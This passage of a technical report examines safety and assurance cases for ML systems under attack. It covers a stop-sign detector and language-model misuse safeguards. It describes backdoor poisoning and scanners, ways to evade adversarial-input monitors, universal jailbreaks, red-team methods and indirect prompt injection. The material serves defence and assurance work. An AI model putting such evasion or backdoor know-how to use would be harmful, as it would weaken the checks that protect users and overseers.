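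| Record | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA build level 1 | A record of the training run exists | Someone may have falsified the record |
| SLSA build level 2 | A hosted build service produced and signed the record | Another job on the service may have interfered with the run |
| SLSA build level 3 | The service also isolated the run and kept the signing key away from it | The recorded data or code may be malicious |
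| AI bill of materials | The supplier declared these components | The list may be incomplete or false |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded files with these hashes | The files may contain a backdoor, or someone may have extracted the chip's key |
| Proof of inference | This answer came from the committed model and this input | The model may contain a backdoor, or the input may be false |
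| Proof of training | These weights came from the stated procedure and the committed data | The data may contain poison, or the attacker may have chosen the random numbers |

Hardware attestation is the most directly useful of these for the car, because it can show that the car loaded the model file that the testers examined. Proofs of training would give stronger evidence about a supplier, but they take far more computation to produce than the training itself, which limits them to fairly small models. The procedure should also specify how the random numbers are chosen, because otherwise an attack like the one that alters only those numbers could pass the check.

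### Certificates against poisoning

A developer who cannot be sure that every picture is clean can train the system so that a small number of poisoned ones do not matter. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method that guarantees this. For a road-sign classifier with 50 parts, it works as follows:

1. A hash function assigns each labelled picture to one of the 50 parts. The choice depends only on that picture, so adding a new one does not move the others.
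2. The developer trains one model on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
3. In use, all 50 models classify the picture and the class with the most votes wins.

An inserted picture goes into one part, so it can change only one model. Suppose 31 models vote "stop", 15 vote "speed limit" and four vote for other classes. Each insertion can switch one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After seven insertions, "stop" still leads by at least 24 to 22. An eighth could force a tie at 23 votes each. The method breaks ties by class order, so the attacker would then win if "speed limit" comes before "stop".

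The guarantee also covers deleted pictures. Altering a picture counts as one deletion and one insertion, and it can affect two models because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The same vote therefore protects against only three altered pictures.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against nine insertions into the training set, which has 50,000 pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they certified at least half against over 500 insertions. An attacker who can choose the target may pick a test picture without that protection.

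The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on so little data. Splitting 100,000 training pictures into 50 parts leaves 2,000 for each model. The number of tolerated insertions cannot exceed half the number of models, so certifying 500 insertions on MNIST takes at least 1,000 models, each with about 60 of the 60,000 training pictures. That may be enough for handwritten digits but not for street scenes. Total training time need not rise much, since each model trains on a small part of the data, but the car has to run 50 networks on every frame.

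*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each picture to train several models. A poisoned picture then affects several votes, but some of those models may already have been voting against "stop", so corrupting them doesn't help the attacker. This method requires training and running more models. Another variant, bagging, trains the models on random subsets of the data and gives a probabilistic guarantee, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

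Better voting schemes may not improve robustness much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If so, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger gains would have to come from models that need less data.

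These certificates also cover backdoors, but only if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. A sticker that fools a clean model is an evasion attack and belongs under subclaim 1. The developer also needs the vote count for the picture that contains the trigger, and nobody has that picture before the attack. The car could count the votes on each frame and treat a narrow lead as a warning.

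The developer of the stop-sign vehicle would also have to extend the vote from classifying signs to finding them in a scene. If all 50 models start from the same pre-trained network, a backdoor in that network can affect every vote. A certificate is most useful together with records of origin. If access logs show that an outside contractor could have added at most five pictures, a certificate against seven insertions covers any insertions the contractor could have made.

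### Scanning finished models

A developer who buys a model often has no access to its training data. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied whether software can find backdoors without that data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of competitions that started in 2020. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks from image classification to language. In each round, research teams received some labelled examples and submitted a detector, which NIST ran offline on hidden models.

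The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's parameters and compares them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models and needs many such models to compare against. The 2023 object-detection round supplied 121 of them. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes the model give a particular wrong answer on many inputs. It needs more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

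Most results are given as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best trigger-inversion results were between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four image-classification rounds, 0.96 and 0.93 in two object-detection rounds, and 0.71 in one round on network traffic. An AUC does not give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the user sets the threshold. Reese and colleagues say false alarms were a major issue throughout the programme.

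Some false alarms about tampering came from real weaknesses. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. The developer of the stop-sign detector should still investigate such alarms, since these weaknesses could defeat subclaim 1.

ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion tool for object detectors, is the most relevant to the vehicle. It picks a pair of classes, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", and searches for a patch that makes the detector mistake one for the other. After a few steps it focuses on the candidate boxes that respond most strongly. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per model on average, while ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It classified 94% of 594 models correctly. The tests covered backdoors that change a detector's output in particular ways, and an attacker who knows the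 tool can try a different attack. One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, that makes triggers harder for gradient search to find.

Detectors often did worse on models unlike those they had been tuned for. One team's entry did well in the third image round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. In a language-model round, four teams achieved a perfect AUC on a test set of only 12 models. Their results varied widely on another set whose backdoors worked less reliably, and the worst was close to guessing. But in a question-answering round, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

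Newer scanners for language models use the models' tendency to memorise training text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with the markers from its chat format, which can make it reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for phrases that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger.

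*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the zero-failure rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

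*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that memorised text helps little when the trigger is a topic, although the paper did not test the complete scanner.

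Scanners can also mistake an unfamiliar training method for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for traces of the trigger in the weight changes from fine-tuning. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the scanner still found all 50 backdoored models in that run. But a test on six clean models can only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 39%, and the correction needs testing on models other than those that prompted it. TrojAI's analysts likewise found that detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

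The value of a scan also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 6% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 6% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 94 with backdoors and 5,994 without, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. That improvement applies only to backdoors like those in the scanner's tests. The developer should therefore plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of the stop-sign detector, including some that the scanner's designers did not consider, and report how many the scanner finds along with the result for the real model.

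## Monitoring and evidence gathered in operation

Tests and scans end when the car goes on the road, but an attacker can still use a sticker or trigger that nobody tried. A runtime monitor is hardware or software that checks the system while it is in use. It is used to limit harm immediately, for example by slowing the car when the camera image looks wrong, and to show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, such as the assumption that signs on the road look like those in the test set. To limit harm, the monitor must respond within a fraction of a second, but a weekly report may be enough to check an assumption. Developers of language models also use monitors, mainly to look for misuse.

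Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard in their templates for Dstl. An environment guard checks for unfamiliar surroundings, a health guard checks whether the model's answers are stable, and a behaviour guard checks that outputs stay within known limits. When a guard raises an alarm, the system can correct its course, slow down, stop or abandon the trip. The templates exclude ML from the guards so that engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. Most detectors of adversarial inputs use ML, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool both the detector and the model.

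### Detectors of unusual and adversarial inputs

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on adversarial examples that challenge both networks. In use, the classifier names a class and the verifier gives a probability for that class. If the classifier answers "speed limit" and the verifier gives that class a probability of 0.1, the anomaly score is 0.9. The system rejects a picture if its score reaches a threshold, set so that about 5% of clean pictures are wrongly rejected. The two networks together took at most about 1.4 milliseconds per picture, fast enough for a car's camera.

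They then attacked the classifier and verifier together. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the verifier caught. The first attack changes each pixel value by up to 8/255, as in the verifier's training. The second attack, which was not used in that training, limits the Euclidean size of the change instead.

| Dataset | Attack | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
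|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel limit | 22% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean limit | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Pixel limit | 25% | 42% |
| SVHN | Euclidean limit | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (objects) | Pixel limit | 29% | 47% |
| STL-10 | Euclidean limit | 47% | 62% |

An attacker can choose the kind of change to make to a picture. When the attacker did so on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier was hardly more likely to raise an alarm on an attacked picture than on a clean one.

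Another common detector design measures how far the network's internal response to a picture is from its usual responses. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested such a detector on heavily altered CIFAR-10 pictures. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught every attack that wasn't designed to evade it. When the attacker's search included a small penalty for the measured distance, the detector caught none of the attacks, and at least 99% of them still fooled the classifier.

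*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) detects attacks by combining three signals from a classifier: the overall strength of its scores, how close its answer is to changing, and whether the answer changes when the image is flipped or cropped. The detector had the best average AUC in a comparison with 15 others on four image networks, but the attacks in that comparison did not try to evade it. Such tests give little evidence of how well a detector works against attackers who know about it.

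The evidence is more encouraging for a detector that looks specifically for stickers. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) identifies which neurons in a network's first layer respond strongly to a picture, repeats this at 20 thresholds, and passes the resulting pattern of clusters to a small classifier. In object-detection tests with patches that fooled the model, SpaNN correctly sorted at least 86% of pictures into attacked and clean. Patches designed to evade SpaNN lowered its detection rate, but they lost their effect on the object detector even faster. That test used one method of designing evasive patches, all meant to hide people, so a developer would have to repeat it with stop signs and other methods. SpaNN can also detect patches that fail to fool the model, which could warn a developer that somebody is attempting an attack.

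A system can respond to a suspicious image without stopping. *AdROD* (2026) describes a system that runs extra models when needed to recover a missed object. In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, it recovered the detection. It added only about 3% to the computation while the sign was too far away for the patch to have an effect.

### Statistical distance checks

SafeML compares a batch of data from operation with the training data. For each measured feature, such as brightness or the output of a neuron, it computes the share of values at or below every level $x$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, one of several that SafeML can use, is the largest gap between the two shares:

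$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{road}}(x)|.$$

A large SafeML distance suggests that the model's accuracy may have dropped, and a person then decides what to do. SafeML does not set the distance at which to raise an alarm. *Keep your Distance* (2022) points this out and proposes a way to choose the threshold and the batch size, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge. DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on measuring ML uncertainty, cites SafeML, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025).

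A check like this is better at detecting slow changes, such as a new sign design, than a single attack. In an hour, a camera at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames, and a stickered sign might appear in 170 of them, or 0.16%. Those frames can change $D$ by at most 0.0016. Even if all the frames were independent, $D$ would have to reach about 0.0041 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing batches of a few seconds would give the stickered frames more weight, but it would also cause more false alarms, because any one street differs from the training average. An attacker who knows which features the check uses can also design a sticker that leaves them almost unchanged.

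Kläs and colleagues recommend checks for unfamiliar inputs only as a last line of defence and question their use in a numerical safety argument. The developer can measure how often such a check raises a false alarm on familiar data, but cannot justify a figure for its detection rate because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar data.

They do give numerical credit to monitors that catch the model's failures on familiar roads. In their stop-sign example, the tests had to support a miss rate of about 0.0015. If the recogniser misses 200 test signs and a monitor flags 85 of them, this supports a detection rate of at least 30% at their 99.99% confidence level, which raises the allowed miss rate to about 0.0021. The credit applies to chance failures. If an attacker can cause misses that the monitor does not flag, the developer cannot claim the credit for those attacks.

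### Cross-checks between sensors

Two sensors that work in different ways seldom fail for the same reason. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each right 90% of the time, would be right 99.1% of the time. Redundancy usually helps real systems less than it would if failures were independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* summarises experiments with conventional software in which adding a second, separately written program reduced the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100. Two programs that each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently of each other, would have reduced it by a factor of 1,000.

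A cross-check needs two separate conclusions to compare, but many cars feed the data from all their sensors into one network, an approach called sensor fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such systems by blurring or distorting the camera picture while leaving the radar data intact. Strong vertical blur reduced the mean average precision of both object detectors by about 25%. One depth-estimation system's average error rose fivefold. False or missing radar points hardly affected the object detectors, which suggests that they relied mostly on the camera. Adding radar to such a network does not by itself protect the car from an attack on the camera.

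The car also needs a rule for which channel to use when two separate channels disagree. The golf cart relied on its lidar for distance and used the stereo camera as a check. An attacker can exploit a rule like this by attacking the sensor the car relies on. If the car responds to disagreement by stopping, an attacker can also stop it by making the channels disagree.

An attacker can also make the camera and lidar show the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into camera images and a matching cluster of points into lidar data. The perception system reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. They edited recorded data and built no attack equipment, so the result shows how the system responds to matching false data but not how easily an attacker could produce that data in real sensors. *SoK* (2026), a survey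 of attacks on vehicle perception, estimates that the two false signals would have to be timed within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

A hidden stop sign is harder to cross-check. Lidar can detect a flat plate beside the road, but it cannot normally read the sign. The map of known stop signs is a more useful second source.

### A simple controller that takes over

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts of the simplex design: a complex, high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the complex controller drives and the simple one is held in reserve. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. For example, the monitor may compute every position the car could reach in the next few seconds and switch before a collision becomes unavoidable.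 *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller does not have to do everything the complex one does; it may only be able to brake.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier version for obstacles. The safety layer in Perception Simplex finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry, without ML. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this, engineers can calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. If the ML layer misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

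The new design also lets the safety layer use the ML layer's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. The team compared the designs in a simulator, forcing the ML layer to ignore a parked obstacle in ten runs of each test.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
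|---|---|---|
| ML layer alone | 100% | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0% | 70% |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, but the older one also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten.

The guarantee assumes that all sensors work correctly and that obstacles do not move towards the car. The tests injected faults after the sensors, so they provide no evidence about lidar spoofing, which breaks the first assumption. The use of lane estimates introduces another weakness, because one attack could corrupt both lane detection and obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues treat the two as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both can use the same camera.

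Their formulas show how much this could increase the risk of unsafe behaviour. Suppose both functions fail, and a lane fault alone would cause unsafe behaviour with probability 0.2, an obstacle fault alone would do so with probability 0.5, and the lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.4. The risk of unsafe behaviour is then 0.20 with Perception Simplex, 0.36 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.60 with no safety layer. Neither design's guarantee covers this case.

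An obstacle detector cannot make the car obey a stop sign that the car has not recognised. A simplex design for stop signs would need its own source of sign locations, such as the map, and a simple rule that the car brakes before a mapped stop line whatever the sign detector reports.

### False alarms and needless stops

Attacks are rare, so even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in a million is under attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean ones. On average, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each attacked frame it catches. With a camera running at 30 frames per second, the driver would face a false alarm roughly every 33 seconds.

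The measured rates are much worse. A detector that catches 22% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, as measured on CIFAR-10, would raise about 46,000 false alarms for each attack it caught.

If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, the monitor would be more dangerous than the attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that intervene too readily as a reason to doubt a monitor's safety argument. An attacker could also set off the alarm deliberately, as with the golf cart's emergency stop. If the developer can tolerate one needless stop in 1,000 hours of driving, the false-alarm rate must be below about one in 100 million frames. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would require about 300 million independent frames without a false alarm, or about 2,800 hours of driving.

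Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames before the car responds helps if false alarms are isolated, but helps less if an odd poster sets off the detector for as long as the poster is in view. The developer should therefore report false alarms per hour on real roads as well as per frame. A milder first response, such as releasing the throttle and consulting the map, reduces the harm from each false alarm. The car can keep the emergency stop for cases where a separate check also finds a danger.

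### Evidence from the field

Once cars are in use, the developer can collect incident reports, near misses and vulnerability disclosures. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing incident reports and hazard logs to see whether assumptions about how often hazards occur still hold. They suggest that collecting threat information may have to be continuous.

An incident report shows that harm is possible but may not show what caused it. Khan and Hasan cite a count by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of 617 crashes related to automated vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024. This total does not show how well the vehicles resist attack. To investigate a missed stop, engineers need the camera frames, the detector's scores, the planner's commands and the identity of the model file. Without these records, they may be unable to tell from the log whether stickers kept the detector from recognising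 a stop sign or there was no sign at all.

Near misses are more common than crashes and can reveal an attack earlier. Suppose cars normally detect a stop sign from 70 metres, and one day they all detect it only from 25 metres. Each car may still stop, so nobody files a report, but a change at a single location suggests that a sticker, dirt or a branch is interfering with detection, and someone can then inspect the sign.

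A vulnerability disclosure is a report from someone who has found a way to attack the system. It can refute a claim before any criminal uses the attack, as can a sticker that fools the system in the developer's own tests.

A period without observed failures is weak evidence that a system can resist attack. Suppose a fleet passes ten million stop signs and no sticker causes a missed stop. The zero-failure rule puts the rate of such failures below about three in ten million signs, if the encounters are independent and conditions stay the same. But that rate is the share of signs attacked multiplied by the success rate of the attacks. If only one sign in 100 million carried a hostile sticker, the fleet probably never encountered one, and the success rate could be 100%. Records of 30 failed attacks would be stronger evidence, because they would put the success rate of similar attacks below about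 10%. Even this figure could be too low, since the developer may never learn of the attacks that worked.

### Events that should reopen the case

New information is useful only if somebody knows which claims it affects, so a developer can agree a list of triggers before the car goes on sale. Some software can update parts of an assurance case automatically, but people still have to obtain the new evidence. This list for the stop-sign vehicle is illustrative, and subclaims 1 to 3 again concern stickers, tampering with the data or model, and a true picture of the road.

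| Event | Claims to reopen | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the detector | Subclaims 1 and 2; claims about monitor performance | Attack tests and proofs for the new file; data records and backdoor scans; alarm thresholds |
| Someone publishes a new sticker attack | Subclaim 1 | Tests of that attack on the model now in the cars, then on the whole vehicle |
| A data or model supplier changes, or reports a break-in | Subclaim 2 | Records of origin, access logs, signatures and backdoor scans |
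| The car gets a different camera or lens | Subclaims 1 and 3 | Tests with printed stickers, smeared lenses and forged frames |
| Someone discloses a way to extract the camera's secret key | Subclaim 3 | Forgery tests with the key; evidence that a repair works |
| The tracker or braking software changes | The top claim about stopping | Attack tests on the whole vehicle |
| A distance check finds a lasting change in road scenes | Claims about failure rates in normal use | A new random sample of signs and a new miss rate |
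| Needless stops become more frequent | The claim that an attacker cannot exploit the safe state | Logs of each stop; tests of forced stops |

A model update can invalidate earlier evidence even when it improves average accuracy. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* reports an experiment with a network that sorted internet traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but the network now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. In a car, such errors might occur where the lidar is also weak, so a cross-check that used to work would fail. The developer should therefore compare the old and new detectors sign by sign and repeat the tests of both channels together.

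Delaying an update that repairs a known weakness can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues advise investigating the risks of both releasing and delaying, and suggest a staged release as one way to gain confidence in a change. Until the new evidence is ready, the developer has to decide what the cars already on the road may do. For instance, if a published sticker defeats the detector, the developer could require the driver to take over at junctions, or allow automated driving only where the map of stop signs is reliable.

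## Safety cases for language-model safeguards under attack

A stop-sign detector causes harm when it gives a wrong answer, but a language model can also cause harm with a correct one, for instance by helping a user develop a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards such as refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The attacker may be a user who wants harmful help, or a third party who plants instructions through indirect prompt injection.

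Neither attack has an agreed perturbation set. A user can rephrase a request, translate it or split it into parts that look harmless, and nobody can list every text that makes the same request. A claim that no attack works would usually be false. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests, for every system it had tested. Developers therefore argue that an attack takes more effort than the attackers they worry about are able or willing to put in.

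UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, gives developers five steps for assembling such an argument:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with third parties either gathering or assessing it.
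4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the requirement.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to work out how many hours of failed attacks are enough, which the principles do not specify.

### Measuring the effort of misuse

The developer in this safety case is hypothetical. Clymer and colleagues present a method and an example simulation. They report no red-team results from a real product, and several inputs would come from expert judgement.

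The top claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase a given class of risks above a threshold $T$. The threshold could be a number of expected deaths a year or an amount of financial damage. Tests have already shown that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that it lacks the ability to help cause harm.

The attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The safeguards are refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily retraining against newly discovered jailbreaks.

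Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that a novice on this route would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them. They may word the requests however they like, start with the easiest and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

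Account bans need a separate test, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to open a new account to their total time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open an account, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. If a new account takes three days and a red teamer would have been banned four times, the developer adds 12 days to that person's total time.

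Because of daily retraining, a real novice can use only a few answers before the next update, whereas a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore updates the test system every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. The case's experts think a novice could use three answers in a day. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extrapolates them.

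### From effort to expected harm

The uplift model converts these curves into expected harm. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ the expected damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this with $p_{\text{none}}$, for a world without the assistant, and with $p_{\text{post}}$, for the assistant with safeguards. The uplift is the difference, $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. (The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$, which appears to be a misprint.)

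The red-team result enters through $p_{\text{post}}$. If a novice makes $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. The safeguards add the evasion time $E(r)$, so

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

With safeguards, the attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success. In the invented example below, evading the safeguards takes as long as all the other work, so a 60-day attempt makes only as much progress as a 30-day attempt without safeguards.

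| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 days | 3 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 1 | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

If a successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage, the unprotected assistant adds $220 million of expected damage a year and the protected one adds $10 million. With a threshold of $50 million, the developer could release the protected assistant. But if there were ten times as many attempts, the protected assistant would add $100 million, which is above the threshold. The experts' estimate of the number of attempts therefore matters as much as the red team's work, and it may rest on very little data.

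The model also assumes that the assistant does not change the number of attempts and affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose them all so that they overstate the risk. If evasion is very slow, the formula can put $p_{\text{post}}$ below $p_{\text{none}}$, which would mean that the assistant reduces risk by wasting attackers' time. A real attacker would give up on the assistant and work without it, so the developer should use the higher probability.

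### The one-month rule

A release decision based on these figures can go out of date when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, continues red teaming after release, and corrects the problem within one month if the risk is heading above the threshold. The correction may be a better safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricted access.

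Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether responding within one month is fast enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and people already partway through an attempt continue at the faster, unprotected rate. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month acts in time.

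The delay exists because attempts are slow. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may fall into this group, since an AI agent can do much of the work.

### Testing the main premises

The safety case needs test requests that represent what attackers would ask. UK AISI's results suggest that this is difficult even within one subject, because some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Differences in safeguard strength are larger between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who tested mainly biological requests could not extend the result to cyberattacks.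 Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, arguing that attackers who fail on these will fail on the rest, but the safety case would need evidence for that too.

Another premise is that the red teamers are at least as able as the attackers. The hypothetical developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, replaces those who perform much worse than the others and excludes anyone with shares in the company. These measures make it plausible that the average red teamer is better than the average novice. But a novice can use a jailbreak that somebody else found. Suppose each person who looks for a universal jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one in a month. A red team of 50 would have about a 5% chance of finding one, while at least one of 10,000 users would almost certainly succeed. The red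 team therefore has to keep working after release and watch the places where people share jailbreaks.

The human hours needed to jailbreak a system can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool is available, a curve based on manual attacks overstates the protection that safeguards provide.

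The restriction to novices may no longer suit the strongest models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A safety case for such a model would need red teams with much larger budgets and a new estimate of how long these attackers would keep trying.

The safeguards also have to stay in place and work in the product as they did in the test. The evidence for this in the example case is mostly the developer's commitments, plus a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. A commitment is weak evidence until the developer has kept it under pressure, so records of practice drills and past response times would help. Someone who steals the model can run it without safeguards, and the UK AISI principles leave protection against theft to other work. The case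 also cannot apply to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove its refusal training for little money and switch off the classifiers.

Finally, the safety case assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. Clymer and colleagues dismiss poisoned training data because, they argue, nobody able to poison the model would want to help novices cause this harm. That argument is about motive, and Souly and colleagues showed that planting a trigger for obeying harmful requests is technically feasible, so data records should also support the premise.

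### Layers of defence and planted instructions

The 2024 assurance cases by Momcilovic and colleagues concentrate on what could go wrong with each defence, and do not estimate the total risk. They place defences in five layers:

1. The interface, with access controls, length limits and warnings.
2. Checks on the input before it reaches the model.
3. The model's own training.
4. Checks on the output before it reaches the user.
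5. Measures that limit harm afterwards, such as running generated code in an isolated environment.

A sixth layer manages the other five by collecting reports, looking for new attack patterns and changing the defences.

They then sketch two cases in Goal Structuring Notation. The first, for a system that translates computer code, supports the claim of robustness with scans for common security flaws and tests that the translated program still works correctly. A counterclaim in the diagram is that attackers may exploit a change of context or complicated cases that the defences do not cover. The second case, for ordinary language, relies on filters for suspicious character sequences and improbable text, and on rewording the input before it reaches the model. Its counterclaims include approximate model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a desired output to an input likely to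 produce it.

Code is the easier case because engineers can run it and measure how much of it their tests cover. No similar measure exists for conversation. Both cases are illustrations without test results, so they show where evidence belongs but not that any system is robust.

The two approaches also count harm differently. Momcilovic and colleagues treat any unintended output that reaches a user as an incident, whatever happens next. In the uplift model, one harmful answer barely changes the risk, because the attacker needs many of them.

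This difference matters when a third party plants instructions in a web page. The attacker may not need an account, so bans and identity checks do not slow them down. They can use one page to target every user whose AI agent reads it, and a single success may be enough to steal a password. A curve based on weeks of repeated requests does not describe this threat. The developer needs the success rate of the best attack, the number of agents likely to meet it, and a limit on what a hijacked agent can do. The fifth layer is meant to provide that limit.

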